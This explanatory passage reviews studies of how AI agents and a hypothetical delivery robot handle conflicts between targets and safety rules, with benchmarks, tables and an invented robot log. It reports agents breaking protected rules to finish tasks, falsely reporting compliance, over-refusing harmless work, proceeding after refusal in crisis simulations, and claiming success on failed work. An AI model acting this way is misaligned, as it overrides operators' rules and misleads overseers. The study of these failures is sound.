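Ignorance of the rules explains few of the violations. When asked separately to judge their own runs, most models called most of their violations unethical. Grok 4.20 did so in 46 of 49 cases, GPT-5.5 in 14 of 17 and gpt-oss-20b in 14 of 23. This doesn't prove that they recognised the problem while they were working, because they had the whole record and instructions to look for misconduct only when judging.

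Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat safety requirements as limits on which plans are available, not as penalties to weigh against the target. This agrees with the argument that a robot shouldn't weigh its limit on harm against parcels and battery charge. But the benchmark compares finished models, so it can't show which kind of training would work.

### Telling an agent not to give up

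Operators often instruct an agent to keep going until the job is done. This is the same kind of persistence that a latch or a boost provides in the earlier mechanisms, but here it comes from an instruction. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such instructions affect whether agents follow rules in 97 office tasks set in seven invented organisations.

In each task Lee and colleagues used, the agent can fully reach the goal only by acting on something protected, such as a payment that still lacks its second signature, and the best permitted outcome falls slightly short. Nobody is available to give approval, so the agent should do what is permitted, then stop and report. The researchers placed the same rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task referred to. They ran each version with and without persistence, meaning instructions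 to finish the work and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early.

A program scored the violations from the records of what the agent had changed. These are the averages for 12 open models in November 2026:

| Where the rule stood | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0 per cent of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 per cent.

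The agents had rarely overlooked the document. In 98.3 per cent of the document violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Another language model read a sample of 98 of these runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents usually cited the user's goal as their justification.

Half of the extra violations came before any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to cause them. Reminders that contained only an automatic marker, with no request to continue, made almost no difference. This suggests that the instruction to finish, rather than the interruption, caused the extra violations. An instruction never to leave work unfinished has to give way to a safety stop.

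The easiest precaution is to repeat the important rules in the instruction itself. Agents broke the rules far less often when the instruction included them. An operator could also tell the agent that a partial result with an explanation counts as finished, although Lee and colleagues didn't try this.

Two of their checks are worth copying. They found that gpt-oss-20b often used no work tools, so some of its good behaviour came from inability to do the task, as with Potham's Scout. They also compared a sample of 178 violations with the agents' final reports, and 60 of the reports falsely claimed that the agent had complied. Evaluators should therefore score agents on their actions rather than their reports.

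### Which instruction takes priority

Developers generally intend the system prompt to outrank the user, so that a company's rules hold whatever its customers ask for. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this ranking with conflicting formatting instructions, which a program can check. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for fewer than five. The six models, mostly from 2024, followed an instruction 75 to 91 per cent of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When two instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in only 9.6 per cent (Qwen 7B) to 45.8 per cent (GPT-4o mini) of replies.

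Social authority influenced GPT-4o mini more than the official ranking of system prompts above user messages. Geng and colleagues put both instructions in one message and attributed one to a majority of experts. Among replies that followed exactly one instruction, GPT-4o mini followed the majority's 77.8 per cent of the time, whereas it had followed the system prompt's 47.5 per cent of the time.

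Newer models follow the ranking much more often. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations in July 2026 on a broader set of conflicts, including restricted topics, private data and forbidden tools. The models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6 per cent of cases on average, and GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from the change in questions.

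Small changes in wording still affected compliance. Models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3 per cent of the time on average, and this rose to 93.2 per cent when the prompt included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The score fell to 85.0 per cent when the prompt also specified the exact words of a refusal, but the models then had to reproduce the refusal as well as follow the rule. Models complied with a ban on one tool in 89.5 per cent of cases, compared with 53.2 per cent for a ban on all tools.

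The layout of instructions can matter as much as their rank. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, keeping the text fixed and changing only how it was delivered, and collected almost 1.9 million replies in October 2026. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first line 72 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the same lines came in separate messages, they followed the first only 23 to 63 per cent of the time. A company could therefore unintentionally change which instruction its robot obeys by moving a rule from one message to another.

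The models also tended to resolve these conflicts without mentioning them. At most 2.92 per cent of the replies that Laddha and colleagues checked mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. Geng and colleagues had earlier found rates between 0.1 and 20.3 per cent. This may be worse for an operator than an occasional wrong choice, because nobody learns that the instructions need fixing.

### Refusing harmless work

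An agent that refused every request would commit no safety violations, so evaluators also need to count *over-refusals*, the harmless requests that an agent turns down.

Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, recorded both kinds of error in more than 2,500 long conversations with 13 models. Some of the simulated users had legitimate jobs and others tried to lead the agent into forbidden ones. These are some of the preliminary rates from September 2026:

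| Model | Unsafe completions | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

The models with the most unsafe completions mostly had the most over-refusals too, probably because a model that can't tell permitted jobs from forbidden ones makes both kinds of mistake. Differences in caution alone would have produced the opposite pattern. There is some sign of a trade-off among the better models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a third as many unsafe completions as Gemini 2.5 Pro but refused more harmless work.

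An operator who sees only an agent's violation rate can miss how often it refuses harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in Li and colleagues' scenarios, but in *RefusalBench* (May 2026) it refused harmless questions about biological research 91.7 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7 per cent of the time. There were only twelve such questions, each asked five times, and developers are especially careful about biology. The result doesn't show that excess caution explains Opus 4.7's lack of violations in Li and colleagues' scenarios.

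Over-refusal can also stop an agent in the middle of ordinary work. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted code and refused to edit them. The researchers had to add a note to every agent's instructions explaining that the files were the agent's own.

Earlier refusals can make a model more likely to refuse harmless tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a June 2026 experiment that gave models a history of refusals and then an ordinary task. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of these tasks without that history and 14.8 per cent after twenty refusals. Llama 3.3 70B went from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent, while Qwen3 30B stayed below 1 per cent throughout. This resembles the balance tests, in which language models seemed to copy their own recent actions. A route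 planner that has correctly refused several streets in the morning might refuse a safe one later, so an evaluator should include harmless requests late in a session as well as at the start.

### Whether stronger reasoning helps

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected before Jiang and Tang that reasoning can make an agent less safe. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, they ran 14,400 simulations of extreme crises with 12 models. The agent's task kept going badly, and it could take one catastrophic action. If it asked a superior for permission, the superior always refused. Among ordinary models, those with better reasoning scores took the catastrophic action less often, but the long-reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, took it unusually often. Better reasoners were also more likely to go ahead after a refusal.

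In Potham's results from the same year, by contrast, the two reasoning models followed the rules best. Neither study settles how reasoning affects rule-following, because models from different developers differ in much more than how they reason.

Laddha and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same Qwen models with reasoning switched off and on. Each instruction had a priority number, and the models were supposed to follow the instruction with the lower number. With reasoning on, the share of replies that followed this ranking rose from 66 to 88 per cent for Qwen3.5 4B and from 73 to 91 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B, but fell from 57 to 56 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. Reasoning thus usually helped these models apply a ranking they had been given. However, the conflicts were over matters such as file names and the order of steps, and the models had no target that gave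 them a reason to ignore the ranking.

The 2026 results are mixed for tasks where a target conflicted with a rule. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their 2025 predecessors. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. GPT's rate rose from 6.3 per cent in version 5.1 to 21.2 per cent in version 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0 per cent in version 4.1 to 62.8 per cent in version 4.20. Violation rates also did not vary consistently with model size. The larger of two gpt-oss models broke the rules more often than the smaller, while the larger of two Qwen models did so less often.

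These figures don't fit the general claim that stronger reasoning makes agents less safe. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far more capable than o1, yet each had the lowest violation rate in its test. Capability alone doesn't make agents safe either, as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 show. The differences between developers are so large that training probably matters more than the amount of reasoning. A direct test would give one model targets it can't honestly reach, with its reasoning switched on and off.

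### From test scores to real work

The researchers planted a conflict in every scenario, so a violation rate of 30 per cent means that the agent broke the rule in 30 per cent of conflicts, not in 30 per cent of all jobs. If one delivery in a thousand involves a real conflict, and the route planner breaks the rule in 30 per cent of those, it commits three violations in 10,000 deliveries. A fleet that makes 5,000 deliveries a day would still see one or two violations daily. The company can use its own records, but not a benchmark, to estimate how often conflicts occur.

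The scenarios are also artificial, which could push the rate up or down. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in deployment, or it may break a rule because it infers that no real person will be harmed. A scenario that combines a missed quota with an unguarded file of patient records is fairly easy to recognise as a test. Scenarios built from real jobs, mixed with others that contain no conflict, would be harder to recognise.

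Most of these scores also don't show why a model failed. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a model may misread an instruction, resolve the conflict wrongly, or resolve it correctly but fail to carry out its decision. Better-placed rules might fix the misreading but would do little for the other two faults. A model's written reasoning can help somewhat to identify the cause, as in Lee and colleagues' sample, but it may not match the process that produced the choice.

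A model's internal activity can give researchers some evidence of how it will resolve a conflict between instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, August 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of its conflicts with the user. A simple classifier could still predict which side would win with 97 per cent accuracy from the model's internal activity just before it began to reply, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier that used only the type and style of the instructions reached 80 per cent.

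They then tried to change the outcome by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity, which raised obedience to the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent in four kinds of conflict. But the pattern that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16 per cent. Activity that predicts an agent's choice, such as the Stanford team found in mice, therefore may not control it. The conflicts were over matters such as list styles and verb tenses, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether a conflict between a target and someone's safety would look the same inside the model.

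## Diagnosing a faulty arbiter

When the delivery robot is stranded with a flat battery, an evaluator can't yet tell whether it ignored its need to charge, wasted its charge driving back and forth, relied on a faulty gauge or found every road to the dock closed. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some of Waymo's driverless cars ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. Lock-out might have caused this, but heavy traffic could also have kept cars with sound arbiters from reaching a charger.

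### What to measure in the log

The log should give the robot's activity, position, charge, backlog and distance to the nearest person for every second, along with the strength of each drive if the arbiter calculates one. Four measures are a good start:

- the number of switches between activities per hour
- the length of every bout
- the share of time lost in switching, which is the time spent travelling between activities divided by the total time
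- the longest neglect of each need, which is the longest stretch in which that need went unserved while it was the most urgent

An arbiter can switch often without being faulty, as the fruit flies did when they alternated between grooming and feeding without losing much. Switch counts and bout lengths mean little unless you also know how much time was lost to switching and the longest time any drive was neglected.

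The evaluator also has to decide what ends a bout, since a two-second stop for a pedestrian shouldn't split one delivery into two. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* bases this cutoff on data from fish that dig and defend a territory. The calculated likelihood that a fish would repeat a task stayed high for about ten seconds after it last did so and then dropped, so the study counted repeats within ten seconds as one bout.

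A *survival curve* shows the proportion of bouts that last longer than a given time. On a logarithmic vertical axis, its shape is a clue to what ends the bouts. If the chance of stopping is the same every minute, the curve is a straight line. A sudden drop at one length suggests a timer or a threshold. A steep line that bends into a shallow one suggests a mixture of two processes. *Bouts, Pauses, and Units of Operant Performance* describes this "broken stick" in the pauses between an animal's responses, where short pauses within bouts mix with long ones between them. In the robot's log, a bend might mean that the robot abandons some trips within a minute and completes the rest. The bend might also come from pooling quiet mornings with busy afternoons, so the evaluator should draw a separate curve for each.

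Some bouts will still be running when the log ends. *A four-state Markov model of sleep-wakefulness dynamics along light/dark cycle in mice* uses a standard formula that can handle these:

proportion surviving = previous proportion × (bouts under way − bouts that end) ÷ bouts under way

If 20 bouts are under way at the start of a minute and 5 end during it, the proportion falls by a quarter. If the log cuts a bout short, that bout counts as under way until then and is excluded afterwards. Discarding such bouts entirely would hide lock-out, because the longest bouts are the most likely to be cut short. The mouse study also reports how often each state follows each other state. A similar count for the robot would show, for example, whether it often turns back just before reaching the dock.

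### Changing one thing at a time

A log can't show what the robot would have done with more charge or fewer parcels. So the evaluator has to change the charge and the number of parcels one at a time, on a closed course or in a simulator, and repeat each test from the same starting state.

She should first test the robot without the conflict, on an empty street with a full battery. If it can't deliver parcels there, the arbiter may not be at fault, and the other tests will be hard to interpret. This test also exposes a robot that seems safe only because it is incompetent, like the language model that rarely took the forbidden key because it could hardly pick anything up. If the robot can deliver on an empty street but fails in a crowd, either it handles the conflict badly or its sensors work poorly in crowds.

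Next, she can vary one need and hold the others fixed. She lowers the battery reading one point at a time until the robot heads for the dock, then raises it until the robot returns to its deliveries. The gap between the two readings measures the robot's persistence, so a very small gap would explain dithering. If the robot doesn't turn towards the dock at any reading, it is locked into delivering or isn't using the gauge. She can then repeat the test with twice as many parcels. If both switching points move, the arbiter is weighing charge against backlog, and if neither does, it is probably using fixed thresholds.

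Interrupting the robot for shorter and longer periods, as in the dove experiments, shows how long its persistence lasts. If it resumes the same activity even after a long pause, its needs may justify that, or a latch may still be set. Changing the needs during the pause can show which. A robot that continues to the dock even though its battery reading has risen to 90 per cent is following an outdated latch.

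The last test raises the task reward while the harm stays the same. A trained policy usually doesn't receive its reward while it works, so changing the points per parcel at that stage has no effect. The evaluator can instead change something the robot senses, such as the number of late parcels. Alternatively, the engineers can train copies with parcels worth 10, 20, 40 and 80 points and the same safety settings, and she can compare their near misses in the same crowd. A constant near-miss rate suggests the limit holds over this range. A steady rise suggests the robot trades safety for deliveries, and a sudden jump suggests a risky plan became worthwhile at that reward. She should check individual days as well as the average.

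### The robot that finds no safe path

A robot can stand still in front of a crowd without being caught, like Buridan's ass, between equally strong drives. In 2010, the roboticists Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*. Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

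One cause is that the planner's predictions, made separately for each person, become less certain the further ahead they go. Suppose two people stand 2 metres apart, and the area each might occupy spreads by 30 centimetres a second in every direction. After 3.3 seconds the two areas meet, and the planner no longer predicts a gap between them.

Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is about to walk, so better predictions of each person don't solve the problem. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, but they would make room if the robot approached. A planner that treats their paths as fixed can't take this into account. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

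Trautman's remedy is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, including how they make room for each other. He tested several planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall. At close to one person per square metre, the best version of his method did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't account for this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

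However, a robot that expects people to step aside endangers anyone who hasn't noticed it, so it should approach slowly and keep its emergency stop. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) instead used a robot that predicts where it would freeze or get in people's way and steers around that zone. This reduced freezing by more than 80 per cent in difficult scenes, but the robot needs space to go round.

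When the delivery robot stops, the evaluator should look up which paths its planner rated as safe. If several were equally good, the robot may be deadlocked. If the planner chose one but the wheels didn't turn, the fault comes after the choice, as when the basal ganglia robot's brakes were only partly released. If no path was rated as safe, she can replay the scene in a simulator and give the planner the paths people actually took. If the robot now moves, poor prediction caused the freeze. If it still doesn't, she can try a planner that predicts that people will make room, then a smaller minimum distance, to see which assumption is blocking it.

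She should also check that the robot had located itself correctly. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to find its position. If this happened, the robot needs better navigation, and changing its drives won't help.

### Displacement activities

An animal torn between two tendencies sometimes does something that seems irrelevant to both. Birds may clean their feathers in the middle of a fight, and one female baboon scratched herself several times while deciding whom to feed beside. *A modest proposal* (Maestripieri, Schino and colleagues, 1992) reviews these *displacement activities* in primates and describes three older explanations. The first is that conflict builds up tension, which the irrelevant act releases. The second is that the two conflicting tendencies inhibit each other, which lets another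 one through. The third is that conflict raises the animal's general arousal, which brings out its most readily available behaviour.

If the drives to attack and to flee both have a strength of 8, and mutual inhibition lowers each by 6, both fall to 2 and a drive to preen with a strength of 3 wins. This fits the evidence that hunger affects displacement feeding and the state of a bird's plumage affects displacement preening. The third activity seems to depend partly on the need it serves.

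Delius (1967), in *Displacement Activities and Arousal*, suggests instead that some of these acts belong to a system that calms the animal. He electrically stimulated 202 places in the brains of gulls and produced preening at 37 of them. The gulls also relaxed at 54 per cent of those 37 places, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

Displacement activities, such as scratching, may not help an animal control itself even if they calm it. Addessi and Schino (2014), in *Do displacement activities help preschool children to inhibit a forbidden action?*, observed 143 children aged two to four who had to resist touching a musical box. Those who held out longer performed more displacement activities. But the rate rose as they waited, and the rate in the first minute didn't predict who would hold out. Addessi and Schino conclude that the activities were a by-product of the conflict.

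The cause of displacement activities remains unsettled. Anselme (2008), in *Abnormal patterns of displacement activities*, finds that the older theories contradict one another and proposes that conflict disrupts attention. *Computational animal welfare* suggests that a drive left unsatisfied for a long time tires, briefly gives way to another and then returns, much as in Blumberg's fatigue model.

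Displacement activities are hard to recognise because they can look exactly like ordinary grooming or feeding. *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment* warns that animals may also scratch more when they are pleasantly excited, and recommends comparing the behaviour with a long record of it.

A robot that needs to avoid a crowd but also deliver late parcels might similarly start cleaning its camera lens. The evaluator can test it with a clean lens and a dirty one, each with and without the crowd. If it cleans a slightly dirty lens only when the crowd is there, the two stronger drives are probably suppressing each other. The repair is to resolve that conflict, because removing the cleaning routine would just leave the robot standing still.

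### Agents that repeat a failed step

A language-model agent can get stuck on a step that has already failed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) measures this in two ways. An agent shows "repetitive action" if it makes the same tool call with the same inputs at least three times in a row, and "stagnant reasoning" if consecutive passages of its reasoning are more than 75 per cent alike. One model had repetitive action in 28.9 per cent of samples and stagnant reasoning in 55.3 per cent. For another, the figures were 12.4 and 3.6 per cent. Evaluators need both measures because either one alone would miss many cases.

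However, repetition is weak evidence of what went wrong. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that investigate faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71 per cent of failed runs but also in 59 per cent of successful ones. Incorrect verification, in which the agent approves a wrong result, appeared in 66 per cent of failures and only 14 per cent of successes. Loops seem to matter more when moves are limited. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found a fairly strong link between more frequent loops and lower success in a mechanical puzzle, where loops often used up the agent's allowance of moves. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts a repeated sequence as a loop only if it brings no observable progress.

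*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) investigates why small models repeat failed calls. Most agent software leaves the failed call in the transcript, followed by the error message. In tests of six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, keeping both made the models more likely to repeat the mistake. Among four possible actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

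Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had succeeded. The text of the failed call accounted for 83 per cent of the effect, so the models were mostly copying the call, not misreading the error. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect. Copying weakened as the models got larger, so the strongest current models may copy less.

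*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to watch a measure of progress, such as the number of tests passed, and step in when it stops improving. It suggests first giving the agent a hint to try something different, then summarising the findings and restarting. Gumaan's results favour the summary, provided it leaves out the text of the failed call.

### Agents that mistake activity for progress

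An agent can also keep trying new things and get nowhere. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website to persuade simulated visitors to sign up. It claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56 per cent of the changes either had no benefit or reduced sign-ups. In one run that accepted every change, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds, then fell to 91 as the agent added testimonials and other plausible extras.

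A stronger model reviewed the files and changes, but 44 per cent of the changes it accepted still reduced sign-ups. When the goal was a list of features that anyone could check in the files, the same reviewer accepted no useless changes. It therefore probably misjudged sign-ups because it lacked information about the visitors.

Accepting only changes that measurably raised sign-ups gave the best final result, an average of 113 compared with 77 when the agent approved its own work. Each average comes from only three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The measure was also too narrow, because it rewarded the agent for removing the email verification step.

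Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary found in *Blind Spots* (October 2026) that weak verification and repeated steps were among the most frequent failures in all three models they studied. On one task, a small model succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but judged 31 successful. An evaluator of the delivery robot should therefore count the parcels customers receive rather than the deliveries the robot reports.

### Symptoms and repairs

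The table starts from what an evaluator would see in the log. Several faults can occur together, so she should repeat the tests after each repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dithering: short bouts and a large share of time lost in switching | Too little persistence, a noisy gauge or mixed motor commands | Lower and raise one need, and measure the gap between the switching points | Widen the gap, smooth the gauge or let only the winning action reach the motors |
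| Lock-out: a need goes unserved long after it has become the most urgent | Too much persistence, an outdated latch or a stuck sensor | Check the sensor, then raise the neglected need in steps | Reduce persistence, clear latches after long interruptions and set a minimum charge |
| Paralysis: the robot stands still with work to do | No path counts as safe, the drives are deadlocked or the brakes are partly on | Look up the paths the planner considered safe, then replay the scene with people's actual movements | Allow for people making room, break ties at random or repair the motor control |
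| A safety limit outbid by reward: more near misses when more is at stake | Harm has a finite price | Raise the task reward and keep the crowd the same | Take the limit out of the sum by using a constraint, a ranking or a shield |
| A safety limit that blocks everything: few violations and hardly any deliveries | The limit is too strict, the penalty is too large or the agent can't find detours | Remove the limit in a simulator, then restore it with an easy permitted route | Set an achievable limit, or train the agent to find permitted routes |
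| Clinging to familiar behaviour: the robot repeats a trained or recent action when a better one is available | Too strong a penalty for unfamiliar actions, a reference policy that lacks the right action, or copying from the history | Retrain with a weaker penalty, or repeat the decision without the history | Add demonstrations, weaken the penalty, shorten the history or put emergency stops in a shield |

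### A worked case of dithering

The log and test results in this example are invented. The robot's dock is four minutes from its delivery area. Driving uses half a percentage point of charge a minute, charging adds 2.5 points a minute, and each delivery takes two minutes.

| Time (invented log) | Event | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Leaves the dock | 33% |
| 09:04 | Starts a delivery | 31% |
| 09:06 | Heads for the dock | 30% |
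| 09:10 | Starts charging | 28% |
| 09:12 | Leaves the dock | 33% |
| 09:16 | Starts a delivery | 31% |
| 09:18 | Heads for the dock | 30% |
| 09:22 | Starts charging | 28% |
| 09:24 | Leaves the dock | 33% |

The cycle repeats all morning. Each hour, the robot switches ten times and delivers five parcels. It loses 67 per cent of its time, or 8 of every 12 minutes, to travelling between the dock and its customers. Neither need waits longer than ten minutes, which is evidence against lock-out. Every bout of charging or delivering lasts two minutes, so the survival curve drops suddenly at that point. Random switching would have produced bouts of different lengths.

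The evaluator first removes the conflict by running the robot in a simulator with its charge held at 80 per cent. The robot delivers 30 parcels an hour, so it can do the task. She then lowers the battery reading, and the robot heads for the dock at 30 per cent. When she raises the reading, it returns to its deliveries at 33 per cent. Doubling the backlog changes neither figure, and the gauge matches a separate meter. The robot is following two fixed thresholds only 3 points apart, although a round trip to the dock uses 4 points.

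The engineers raise the upper threshold to 80 per cent. The robot now works for 96 minutes before each trip to the dock, where it charges for about 21 minutes. Travel takes up 6 per cent of its time, and it delivers about 23 parcels an hour. But customers now wait up to 29 minutes while it is away, compared with 10 before. An upper threshold of 55 per cent would cut the longest wait to 19 minutes, and the robot would still deliver about 21 parcels an hour, so a company with impatient customers might prefer it.

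The evaluator then has to repeat the safety tests. The robot used to spend 10 minutes of every hour among customers and now spends more than 40, so it could have four times as many near misses an hour without driving any less carefully.
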